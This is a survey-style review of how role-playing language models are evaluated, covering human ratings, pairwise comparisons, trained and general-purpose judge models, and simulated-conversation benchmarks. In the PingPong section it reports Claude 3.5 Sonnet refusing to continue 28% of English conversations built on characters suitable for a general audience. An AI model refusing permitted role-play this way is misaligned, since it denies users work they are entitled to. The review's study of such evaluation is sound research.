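GPT-4 did worse than CharacterGLM-66B, with a total nearly twice as high, mainly because it repeated itself more. Repetition accounts for 12 of the 13.6 points between them. Without it, the totals would be 12.0 for GPT-4 and 10.4 for CharacterGLM-66B. GPT-4 was out of character less than half as often as CharacterGLM-66B.

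The formula gives every fault equal weight, and the result depends on that choice. If an out-of-character reply counted four times as much as any other fault, the two models would be nearly level, at 39.7 and 39.8. At five times, GPT-4 would win by 43.3 to 47.7. A user talking to an ancient poet may well mind one mention of a smartphone more than five stale phrases. However, repetition tends to get worse during a conversation, because the model imitates its own earlier replies. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of how the company builds role-playing models for its apps Talkie and Xingye, calls such flaws "contagious".

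The annotators' overall ratings don't follow the formula. SparkDesk repeated itself in 72.5% of its turns and has a total almost three times GPT-3.5's, but annotators rated it slightly higher overall. (A total can exceed 100 because one reply can have several faults.) GPT-4 had the second-best rating among the 11 models with a turn-level total, but only the fifth-best total. The mismatch may be partly due to the definition of repetition, which includes repeating content from the profile. If the profile lists a catchphrase, a character who uses it is doing as asked, but a strict annotator would mark it as a fault.

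Subtracting proactivity is also questionable, because a shy roommate shouldn't take charge of the conversation the way an overbearing boss would. A habit can score well in each turn but make the conversation as a whole worse. Zhang, Tang and colleagues give the example of a character who ends every reply to a distressed user with a question such as "Did something happen?" One such question seems attentive, but after ten the character no longer seems to be listening. The study's annotators therefore scored whole conversations, on criteria that included whether the character gradually lost its distinctive voice and whether it used details from much earlier.

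### Choosing between two replies

For the direct comparisons, Zhou and colleagues took 24 characters from their test set and from use of the deployed system, and limited the conversations to small talk, interviews and love scenes. At each turn, two models replied to the same message, and the annotator picked the better reply or called a tie. The conversation then continued from the winning reply, or from a random one after a tie.

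| CharacterGLM-66B against | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all conversations | 44 | 11 | 45 |
| GPT-4, celebrities | 35 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-4, daily life | 40 | 13 | 47 |
| GPT-4, games and videos | 45 | 6 | 49 |
| GPT-4, virtual love | 55 | 4 | 41 |
| MiniMax, all conversations | 48 | 7 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5, all conversations | 46 | 11 | 43 |
| CharacterGLM-12B, all conversations | 59 | 7 | 34 |
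| CharacterGLM-6B, all conversations | 67 | 2 | 31 |

CharacterGLM-66B's near tie with GPT-4 averages a clear win in romance with losses in every other category. It would have finished ahead if the test had included more love stories, but GPT-4 would have won a test of celebrities and fictional characters, which most role-playing benchmarks use. Zhou and colleagues attribute CharacterGLM-66B's advantage in romance to the GPT models' more neutral stance.

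GPT-3.5's overall rating was 0.72 below CharacterGLM-66B's, but it won almost as many of the direct comparisons, possibly because the two models share a conversation in those comparisons. If GPT-3.5 writes a dull reply and loses the turn, the conversation continues from the other model's livelier reply, so GPT-3.5's mistakes don't accumulate as they would in a conversation of its own.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much an inherited conversation can affect a model's scores. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's side, and rewrote the character's side to make it better or worse. Four models then continued each version. On a five-point scale, the better history raised their scores by about 0.21 and the worse one lowered them by about 0.13. These shifts are large compared with the 0.06-point gap between CharacterGLM-66B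 and GPT-4, but they can't fully explain GPT-3.5's result. CharacterGLM-12B, which had a similar overall rating to GPT-3.5 and was tested under the same rules, lost by 25 points.

Annotators also tended to prefer longer replies. In small talk, CharacterGLM-66B trailed MiniMax by 10 points when MiniMax's reply was longer and led by 8 when its own was longer. Love scenes showed a similar pattern. Length made little difference in interviews, possibly because longer replies could turn into lists. When MiniMax, playing Elon Musk, was asked about his contributions to technology, it gave a numbered list of companies, and annotators preferred a short paragraph.

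Raters who choose between two replies can't record a failure that both models share. Zhou and colleagues print a conversation in which the models play Tong Xiangyu, the innkeeper in the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*, who is famous for her Shaanxi accent. Neither model gives her any trace of the accent, and CharacterGLM-66B wins several turns in which she professes her love.

The direct comparisons give some support to the claim that CharacterGLM-66B holds up well in long conversations. Against MiniMax, it was 3 points behind in the first five turns and 7 points ahead in turns 16 to 20. But the improvement came from small talk and interviews. In love scenes, where the model was supposed to be strongest, it went from 4 points ahead to 1 ahead, then 8 behind, then 1 ahead again.

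Twenty turns may also be too few. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that a model's behaviour in the first round doesn't represent how it behaves later, because it drifts from the character back towards its default manner. This happened faster when the user wanted a task done than when the conversation was about the character. Larger models drifted less, but they still drifted. In its own 100-turn tests, MiniMax found that most models deteriorated after turn 20, with weaker prose, slower plots and increasingly long replies. If so, CharacterGLM's annotators usually stopped at about the point where the deterioration begins.

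### How far raters agree

Judges trained on human ratings can only be as good as those ratings, so later studies have looked more closely at agreement between raters. Agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. For *ANIMASK* (2026), which tests role-play in simulated story worlds, annotators checked 100 verdicts about characters' knowledge and were unanimous on 90. In *Speech-DRAME* (2025), a study of spoken role-play, agreement was moderate to substantial for most qualities once the instructions clearly separated them. It was lowest for emotion.

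Personality seems to be especially difficult to rate reliably. *RPGBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for role-playing games, randomly split its human ratings into two groups. When people rated the consistency of a character's personality directly, the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.649. When the ratings came from a personality questionnaire, the correlation was −0.310, so models that scored well in one group tended to score badly in the other. The models' personality scores were also close together, which leaves few differences for raters to agree on.

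MiniMax argues, plausibly, that people agree more easily on which replies are wrong for a character than on which are best. Its example is a tsundere, a type from Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. If a user asks her "Do you like me?", she could blush and deny it or call the user annoying, and people will disagree about which is better. But nearly everyone who knows the type will see that "Yes, I really like you" is wrong. The company therefore built its own benchmark around detecting mistakes. Its argument makes turn-level marking look more reliable than ratings of engagement, provided that someone can justify the weights.

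Averaging also improves agreement between raters. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that their three annotators agreed only moderately on single conversations, but the model rankings from their averages over 100 conversations per model had correlations between 0.79 and 0.88. The averages for all ten models fell between 2.96 and 3.38, so even raters who agree on the order may be separating models that most users couldn't tell apart.

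Some disagreement between raters reflects different tastes rather than error. Zhu, Du and colleagues had five volunteers chat with characters they chose themselves and record their satisfaction at each turn, over 5,133 turns in total. The researchers used a program to write scoring rules for each person from that person's earlier ratings. On held-out conversations, these rules matched people's satisfaction better on average than a general standard of quality did. The researchers also compared 16 models using simulated users trained on the volunteers' messages, and different models came first for different people. Someone who likes a romance to develop slowly will mark down a model that another user enjoys for its rapid conflicts, and averaging their ratings gives a score that describes neither user's experience.

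### Engaging partners and faithful imitations

A character can be fun to talk to without being much like the original, and the two qualities were partly separate in CharacterGLM's results. GPT-4 was rated higher for consistency and gave fewer out-of-character replies, while CharacterGLM-66B was rated higher for engagement and beat GPT-4 in love scenes. GPT-4 therefore looks like the better choice for imitating Lu Xun, the early twentieth-century Chinese writer, and CharacterGLM-66B for providing companionship. Annotators consider both qualities in the overall rating, and each decides privately how much weight to give them.

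The conflict is sharpest with unpleasant characters. A cold or hostile character should sometimes refuse to talk, which is faithful but gives the user little to respond to. In one of CharacterGLM's published conversations, a man who bullied the user at school comes to apologise. Within a few turns he pulls her into his arms and covers her eyes while listing his old pranks, and the annotator prefers this to MiniMax's vaguer apology. His profile says that he bullied her because he had a crush on her, so the scene is in character. But a model that turned every bully into an admirer could win many such turns, and the annotators' choices alone wouldn't reveal that it was doing so.

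People who use character services often want something other than imitation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied Reddit posts by Character.AI users and 2,468 descriptions of characters on the site, and found users who sought out explicitly romantic, flirtatious or sexual conversations. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young users' conversations as creative, rebellious and emotional play. One user went to the characters "to rant and vent" and at other times "created chaos with them". Another had a favourite character from a book they were writing. Only that user could judge whether the model played the character faithfully, because a tester would have no script or encyclopedia to check it against.

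Users do appear to care about fidelity. When MiniMax replaced the model behind its characters with one it considered better, long-term users complained on social media or manually switched back because the characters no longer sounded like themselves. The company also found that users regenerate replies mostly at turning points, such as confessions of love, which suggests that they have a definite idea of what the character should say. These are MiniMax's own observations, published to promote a model, but the complaints were unflattering to the company.

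Those users judged fidelity by how the character had behaved over months of earlier conversations. This kind of fidelity helps keep people engaged, and it may have little to do with the original work or even the written profile. CharacterGLM's annotators had only just created the characters they rated, so they had no such history to compare them against.

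## Language models as judges of role-play

Many recent role-playing benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which costs far less than using human annotators. CharacterGLM's annotators had to hold at least 260 long conversations, and a team with a newer model would have to hire people to repeat the work. How closely a judge model's scores match people's depends heavily on what it has to judge and what information it gets.

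### What the judge receives

A judge's prompt usually contains the character's profile, the conversation so far, the reply, and instructions for rating it. Some testers add a reference answer, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do in *From Facts to Insights*, where the judge is GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Their characters are invented people, such as a specialist in legal aid for the elderly. GPT-5.1 scores each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities (information, logic, consistency with the character, and attractiveness as conversation) and gives a brief reason for each score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instruct it to take off marks for numbered lists, for bold type, and for advice that weighs both sides and commits to neither, since a character with strong convictions would take a position.

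Scoring each reply separately lets a new model's average go straight into an existing table, but the judge has to decide each time what separates a 3 from a 4. In a pairwise comparison, it only has to choose the better of two replies or conversations. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, argue that pairwise comparison suits role-play better because even people apply a rating scale inconsistently when tone and emotion matter. However, it can require many comparisons. CharacterArena, the pairwise test in *CPO* (2025), uses 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns for each pair of models, so ranking ten models by comparing all 45 pairs would take 2,250 comparisons.

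General studies of judge models have found that the order of the options, the length of a reply and its resemblance to the judge's own writing can all affect the verdict. There is much less evidence about how large these effects are in role-play. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shuffles the options to counter any effect of order, but doesn't report how large that effect would have been. In the RoleLLM test, GPT-4 slightly preferred RoleLLaMA's replies to RoleGPT's. This is only weak evidence against a bias towards the judge's own style, because RoleLLaMA was trained on GPT-4's replies.

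### Judges trained on human ratings

A benchmark's builders can train a smaller model to predict human ratings instead of instructing a general-purpose model to judge. Tu, Fan and colleagues did this for CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024. It contains 1,785 conversations involving 77 characters from novels and scripts, and the model being tested has to write a character's next reply. Twelve of its 13 measures cover the quality of the conversation, fidelity to the character, and appealing qualities such as empathy and varied expression. The other is a personality test. The trained judge, CharacterRM, scores the replies, so users don't have to hire annotators.

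Zhou, Huang and colleagues point out in *CHARACTERBENCH* that ordinary replies are difficult to rate on many measures. If a user remarks "You must have sacrificed a lot", the reply may show the character's opinions, but it probably won't show whether he wrongly claims to know about computers. Their benchmark therefore has questions written to bring out one quality at a time, such as a question about computers for a character from seventeenth-century England. For most qualities, the judge also receives the part of the profile or conversation that the question is meant to test.

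Two annotators rated each of 22,859 replies from seven models, and a third joined them to settle any disagreement. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used 19,609 of the rated replies to train CharacterJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model, and kept the rest for testing. CharacterJudge rates each reply ten times and takes the most common score. The table shows how closely several judges' scores correlated with human scores on the Chinese test. "Knowledge limits" means staying within what the character could know.

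| Judge | Average of all measures | Memory of the conversation | Factual accuracy | Knowledge limits | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the target | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, with the target | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4, with the target | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| CharacterJudge, without the target | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
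| CharacterJudge, with the target | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

CharacterJudge beat GLM-4, the best general-purpose judge, by 0.20. Much of that lead depends on the target. Without it, CharacterJudge's average falls to 0.51, and it does worse than GPT-4o at checking whether a character remembers the conversation. Training helped most with judging human-likeness and engagement, which have no target. GPT-4o's scores on these two qualities were only weakly related to people's scores.

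CharacterJudge did as well on unfamiliar characters as on those in its training data. However, the same seven models wrote the replies in both cases, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge replies from a new model.

To test CharacterBench as a whole, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had ten annotators talk with ten models, much as in the CharacterGLM study. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with CharacterBench's but only 0.21 with CharacterEval's. Leaving ties aside, Kendall's tau, which they also reported, implies that CharacterBench put about 81% of the pairs of models in the same order as the annotators did, and CharacterEval about 57%, where chance would give 50%. Ten models are few for such a comparison, and the team was testing its own benchmark. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own products, though, since CharacterJudge placed CharacterGLM, which several of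 the same researchers had built, well below Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.

Ding and colleagues tested CharacterRM on their own benchmark, RoleRMBench, instead of the one it was built for. RoleRMBench consists of pairs of replies in which annotators found one reply better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. A judge has to choose the same reply, and guessing would score 50%. CharacterRM scored 61.1%, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o, 67.6% for GPT-5 and 65.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judging from the percentages, RoleRMBench has only about 430 pairs, so the differences among the three general-purpose models mean little, but CharacterRM appears to be weaker than GPT-4o. CharacterRM was trained on Chinese dialogue, while RoleRMBench also draws on English datasets, which may explain some of the gap.

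RoleRM, the judge that Ding and colleagues trained themselves, scored 88.3%. It gives each reply a number r, and the difference between two replies' numbers determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two replies with equal numbers each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a reply whose number is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For much of the data, annotators ranked five replies at a time, which gives ten pairs per ranking. When Ding and colleagues trained only on the four pairs of adjacent replies in each ranking, the model didn't learn to score replies consistently.

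The annotators who ranked RoleRM's training data used much the same criteria as the test, an advantage the other judges lacked. Even so, RoleRM's lowest category score was 80.3%, for judging how well responses kept to the character's personality and tone, which most people would probably expect a role-playing judge to do best.

### Recognising who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could recognise a character's lines, such as Ron Weasley's, before trusting it to judge how well someone plays that character. Their benchmark, PersonaEval, gives the model a line from a named speaker and the reply to it. The model must identify who is replying from four candidates, each with a profile. It assigns each candidate a probability, with the four adding up to 1, and the candidate with the highest probability counts as its answer.

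Of the 28,565 items, 26,208 come from 771 English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays in CharacterEval, and 699 from a *Wired* video series in which experts explain a subject to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert. For the *Wired* items, the model chooses among five levels of knowledge.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the items difficult. For the novels and screenplays, they used three embedding models to choose the wrong options, each model supplying the candidate whose profile was most similar to the right one's. They then removed very short replies, along with every item for which Qwen-max, a strong Chinese model, had given the right answer a probability above 50%. About a quarter of the original 110,000 items remained.

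| Model | Right answer, all items (%) | Right answer among top two (%) | Novels (%) | Screenplays (%) | Videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4 | 71.6 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 83.2 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 91.3 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 90.0 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 92.6 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

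Twenty students, half of them doctoral, answered 50 questions each with no time limit and averaged 90.8% correct. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge in role-playing studies, scored 40.9%.

Models trained to reason at length before answering were better judges. QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without that training. The versions of ByteDance's Doubao models fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the ordinary versions, so a model that is good at playing characters isn't necessarily good at judging them.

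### Is recognition a precondition for judging?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge can't credibly assess a portrayal if it can't tell who is speaking, because it might blame one character for another's words. But in most role-playing tests, the judge is told which character the model is playing. It can then notice an anachronism, such as an ancient poet discussing smartphones, even if it couldn't tell the poet's lines from those of three similar poets.

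A weaker form of the argument is more convincing. If a judge can't tell Ron from Hermione, it probably won't notice when a model playing Ron sounds like Hermione. It could still catch contradictions and lapses into the assistant's voice, but it would judge fine differences in characterisation poorly.

The printed examples suggest that PersonaEval depends more on deduction than on recognising speaking style. In one, the unknown speaker recalls something "Mr. Weasley" said. That rules out Ron, who would call his father "Dad", but Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Ron with 85% confidence, on the grounds that he would naturally quote his father. Earlier research found that even specialised authorship models do little better than chance on single lines of fiction. People probably score highly by using clues like this one, so the models seem to be weak at using evidence from the conversation.

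In another example, Harry is thinking about Ron's attitude when someone tells him that he's "getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy". The speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75%, partly because the speaker's private thoughts were so cautious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues state that people wrote all the source material, but that is unlikely to be true of these thoughts. The novel mostly follows Harry's point of view, so Rowling had no need to report what Ron was thinking. An item from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* gives clearer evidence. It includes a private thought of Tom Sawyer's, although Huck narrates the book, so the thought must have been added, probably by a language model during the preparation of the dataset. Gemini may therefore have answered incorrectly because Rowling didn't write Ron's thoughts and they did sound more like Hermione.

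The answer key and the lists of candidates have problems too. In an item from *A Storm of Swords*, the key names Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but the accompanying explanation correctly identifies his son Tyrion. The candidates include both "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister". Because the wrong candidates are the ones most similar to the right one, they are likely to include a second entry for the same person. A sensible model would split its probability between the two entries, giving neither more than 50%, so the item would pass the filter even if it were easy.

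It isn't clear how many items have this flaw. But the students would have seen few of them, because their questions came from cases where DeepSeek-R1 was confidently wrong, and a model's confidence is low when it is split between two names for the same person.

The 68.8% and 90.8% scores are therefore not directly comparable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues think the gap understates the true difference, since they gave people questions that a strong model had failed. They may be right, but those questions could also be unusually clear to people. The students' success does show that many of the models' confident mistakes were real. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best judges available now.

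### Close agreement with GPT-5.1

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report much better results for GPT-5.1 as a judge. Two annotators scored replies to 200 randomly chosen questions, using the same information GPT-5.1 had. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.88 between the two annotators.

The task probably made agreement easier. The questions test whether a character can interpret facts from earlier in a conversation. In one example, a user asks why a Ms. Zhang has stopped taking part in community activities. She has been in treatment for tuberculosis, and her neighbours have been avoiding her. The intended explanation is that she fears stigma, so a reply that suggests checking her symptoms misses the point. A judge with a reference answer can see this without much sensitivity to character. The correlations are averages over the four qualities,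 so agreement on attractiveness could be lower than agreement on logic.

GPT-5.1 also supplied the reward for training the study's top-ranked system, so that system might have learned to write what GPT-5.1 scores highly. A correlation with human ratings across several systems wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a judge can agree with people overall and still overrate one system. The effect was probably small here, since a version of the system trained only on examples averaged 4.15, compared with 4.16 for the version trained on GPT-5.1's scores.

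Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report over 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. They subtract the relative difference between the two judges' average scores for a system from 100%. The same formula would give 89% agreement between GPT-5.1's scores for the worst and best systems in the study. Two judges could have nearly identical averages and still disagree about most individual replies.

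Judge models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of court cases, three judge models agreed more closely on how comprehensive an answer was than the human annotators did. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Using several judges, as the role-playing benchmark PingPong does, can't remove an error that they all share.

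### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge works from | Task | Result for general-purpose judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | Two lines and the candidates' profiles | Name the speaker | 68.8% correct at best |
| Ding and colleagues | A profile, a conversation and two replies | Choose the reply people preferred | 65% to 69% correct for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
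| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | A profile, a conversation, a reply and usually a target | Rate one quality | Correlation of 0.48 at best |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | A profile, a question, a reply and a reference answer | Rate four qualities | Correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 |

Correlations and percentages correct are hard to compare directly, but there is a rough conversion. If two sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs that they put in the same order is

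1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The best general-purpose judge on CharacterBench, with a correlation of 0.48, would agree with people on about 66% of pairs, which is very close to the results on RoleRMBench. GPT-5.1's correlation of about 0.83 corresponds to 81% agreement. These figures are approximate because ratings on a short scale don't exactly follow a bell curve, but the choice of statistic can't explain a gap this wide.

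A newer judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on RoleRMBench. The reference answer probably matters more. On CharacterBench, telling GPT-4o what a question was testing raised its correlation with human ratings of knowledge limits from 0.44 to 0.56, and CharacterJudge gained even more from the same information. Judges seem fairly reliable when they can check a reply against something definite, and much less so when they have to decide unaided which of two replies is more engaging or more in character.

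PersonaEval is compatible with the GPT-5.1 result because it measures a different skill, on items chosen to be hard for a model. It suggests that one reason judges go wrong without a reference answer is that they sometimes rely on a general impression of tone over plain evidence in the conversation. But a reference answer favours one of many good replies, even if a judge is more flexible about wording than Rouge-L.

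The agreement found for GPT-5.1 doesn't carry over to the judges other researchers use. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) still relies on the trained judges of CharacterEval and CharacterBench, and on GPT-4o-mini for CoSER, a benchmark based on novels. The trained judges learned from people's ratings of much older models, and may be less accurate on newer models' writing.

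## Simulated conversations and scenes

In many role-playing tests, the judge model sees only one question and one reply, so it can't detect failures that develop over a conversation. CharacterGLM's annotators could, because they held long conversations themselves. Since 2024, several benchmarks have used language models instead of people to play the user or the other characters in a scene.

### How characters wear out

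For RMTBench, Xiang and colleagues ran ten models through conversations of about 25 rounds and scored every reply. The table shows their per-round scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the first five and last five rounds.

| Model | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 72.6 |
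| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-Large | 75.0 | 65.3 |

Mistral-Large trails ChatGPT-4o by less than 3 points in the first five rounds and by more than 16 in the last five. Xiang and colleagues conclude that closed models maintain their performance and open ones decline, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, also declined somewhat. The questions differ from round to round, so the gaps between models are more informative than any one model's rise or fall.

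A judge can score every reply and still rank models wrongly if it looks at each reply separately. For DynSess, Zhang, Tang and colleagues had three annotators hold 50-turn conversations with five models playing eight characters, then rate the models. A judge that read whole conversations agreed with the annotators on which of two models had better interactive ability 83% of the time. When it scored one turn at a time, agreement fell to 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The turn-by-turn judge was evidently rewarding something that people disliked over a long conversation, perhaps ending every reply with a question. But five models make only ten pairs, so one odd model could account for much of the reversal. For coherence, the same change lowered agreement only from 73% to 63%.

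### A model that plays the user

*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) uses three kinds of model. The player is the model being tested, and it receives a card describing its character. The interrogator simulates a user, and it receives a summary of the character and a situation to act out. Judges then read the finished conversation.

In one example, the player, Llama 3.1 405B, takes the role of Makise Kurisu, a sarcastic 18-year-old neuroscientist, and the interrogator's task is to convince her that she is a bot. The interrogator begins by telling her there is something robotic about her brilliance. She replies that logic is a strength in a scientist, and later compares the idea that she is in a simulation to a bad science fiction novel.

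In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged the replies and wrote the user's lines, and it could see the character's full profile. Gusev abandoned this partly because real users often don't know the whole profile, and partly because asking questions doesn't require such an expensive model. In the second version, GPT-4o Mini plays the user, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o judge the replies. Each judge rates every reply from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency, and Gusev averages their scores. Models that write unusually long replies lose points.

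Pairing eight characters with eight situations gives 64 conversations per model, at a cost of less than $3. The average of the two judges' scores correlated at 0.60 with the ratings of five annotators on 250 English samples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in English with 4.65 and GPT-4o came tenth with 4.50, but the margins of error were between 0.05 and 0.09, so most of the order within the top ten is uncertain.

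Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused to continue in 28% of its English conversations, although Gusev had chosen characters and situations suitable for a general audience. The leaderboard lists refusals in a separate column, and the model ranked first despite them, though a user who encountered refusals that often might rank it lower.

PingPong's 64 conversations are also short. They average 4.5 replies each, so they end well before the point where RMTBench's weaker models fell behind.

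### A scene with the whole cast

A tester can also have the model talk to copies of itself instead of a user. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with scenes from novels. They obtained 771 of the top 1,000 books on a Goodreads list and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 29,798 conversations, which average 13 turns, and to write profiles of 17,966 characters. The spoken lines come from the books. Each message can also contain actions and private thoughts, some of which Claude inferred from the context, so a character can respond without speaking.

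Given-circumstance acting is a test named after a method of the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, who had actors perform within specified conditions. The test starts from a scene's setting and its characters' profiles and motivations, without the dialogue. The tested model plays each character in turn. According to the notes released with *CoSER Models*, another model decides who speaks next. The environment is also a role, and it supplies physical events and crowd reactions.

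A judge then compares the new scene with the original and looks for flaws in four areas: consistency with the storyline, quality of the storyline, fidelity to the characters, and how human they seem. The judge rates each flaw's severity from 1 to 5, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). That paper uses 100 conversations from books in its training data and 100 from other books.

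*ACTOR* (2026) includes an example of a simulated conversation going wrong. Two characters, both played by Qwen2.5-7B, are discussing a model of a dome. They start with the design, but then one of them, Tommaso, addresses himself by name, and both declare their shared purpose and describe almost the same handshake. Neither description would seem wrong on its own. CoSER-8B, a model that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on their scenes, avoids the repetition and raises a question about the dome's shape, though it soon turns to general reassurance.

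Because the model plays every character, a weak model also has weak partners, and its mistakes build on each other. This is a fair test for a game in which one model runs all the characters, but it is less useful for predicting a conversation with a person, who can change the subject when the conversation stalls. The original scene gives the judge a definite reference, but a good scene could develop differently from it. A model that remembers the novel also has an advantage, even if the book wasn't in its role-play training data.

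### Conversations with a purpose

RMTBench is built around what users want from a character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user messages to the benchmark's 80 characters. Human inspectors then removed or replaced poor messages, leaving 8,156.

The simulated users have five aims. Some are curious about the character, and some test whether the model stays in character by asking questions such as "Which company developed you?" Some want help that suits the character, such as philosophical guidance from Socrates. Others make increasingly offensive or increasingly sensitive remarks over five rounds.

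The remaining users mention their preferences and expect the character to remember them. For example, one user is considering Finland, Australia or Egypt for a trip in August, would rather avoid the heat, and had a bad experience in Melbourne. When this user later asks for a recommendation, the character should suggest Finland.

Qwen2.5-72B scores the replies on seven measures. Four apply to every conversation: expressing emotion, understanding the user's emotions, moving the plot forward and understanding the character. The other three, which apply only where relevant, are hiding that the character is an AI, handling unsafe requests and remembering preferences. The next table shows overall averages and scores on two of the measures.

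| Model | Average, English | Average, Chinese | Hiding that it is an AI, English | Remembering preferences, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 81.4 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 44.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 82.3 | 70.5 | 46.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 73.7 | 80.4 | 93.3 | 38.4 |
| Mistral-Large | 69.1 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 | 35.0 |

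No model reached 50 for remembering preferences in either language, even though Xiang and colleagues had checked that Qwen2.5-72B could identify the preferences from the user's messages alone. That model scored 35.0 on the full conversations and only 40.0 on the shorter blocks they were assembled from, so length explains little of the failure. The model may lose track of the user's preferences among its own replies, or playing a character may interfere with remembering them.

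The user's messages do not change in response to what the character says. For example, if Socrates answers with a question, as he should, the user's next message does not respond to it.

### Fixed and live histories

Many tests fix the whole history, including the character's earlier replies, and have each model write only the next one. SimulBench, which tests non-human simulation, also uses fixed scripts. Every model then faces the same situation, which makes differences in scores easier to interpret. But these tests can't show whether a model would have gone wrong earlier in the conversation, because the earlier replies are already written.

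*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations and then saves them as a fixed test set. It places 20 test characters in scenes from 180 Chinese and English books, where they talk with other characters. At each of the test character's turns, two models each propose a reply, and GPT-4.1 chooses which reply to keep and which quality the turn is best suited to test. This produces 7,181 points at which a new model can be asked for its own reply.

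GPT-4.1 compares that reply with one of its own, in both orders. The tested model earns 3 points for a much better reply, 1 for a slightly better one, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. The final score is the model's points as a percentage of the maximum, so a model that tied every time would score 16.7, and one that was slightly better every time would score 33.3. OpenAI's o3 led in English with 44.0, and DeepSeek-R1 led in Chinese with 73.4.

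Wu and colleagues found that their test separated four models more clearly than CoSER's did. Some of that difference may come from the scoring rule, which triples the reward for a clear win. The frozen histories contain the better of two replies at each turn, which gives a weak model good examples to follow.

To measure how much earlier replies affect a model's score on RMTBench, Xiang and colleagues replaced five models' own earlier replies with ChatGPT-4o's. The average score rose by about 4 points. Across the benchmark's two languages, Qwen2.5-7B gained nearly 7 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet just over 1, so the replacement made the models' scores more alike.

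In a 2026 experiment, Zhu, Du and colleagues had four models continue better and worse versions of the same conversations. The worse versions told the same events in more generic, repetitive language. GPT-5.5 scored the new replies from 1 to 5. The results show that newer models differ in how much they depend on the conversation history.

| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
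|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

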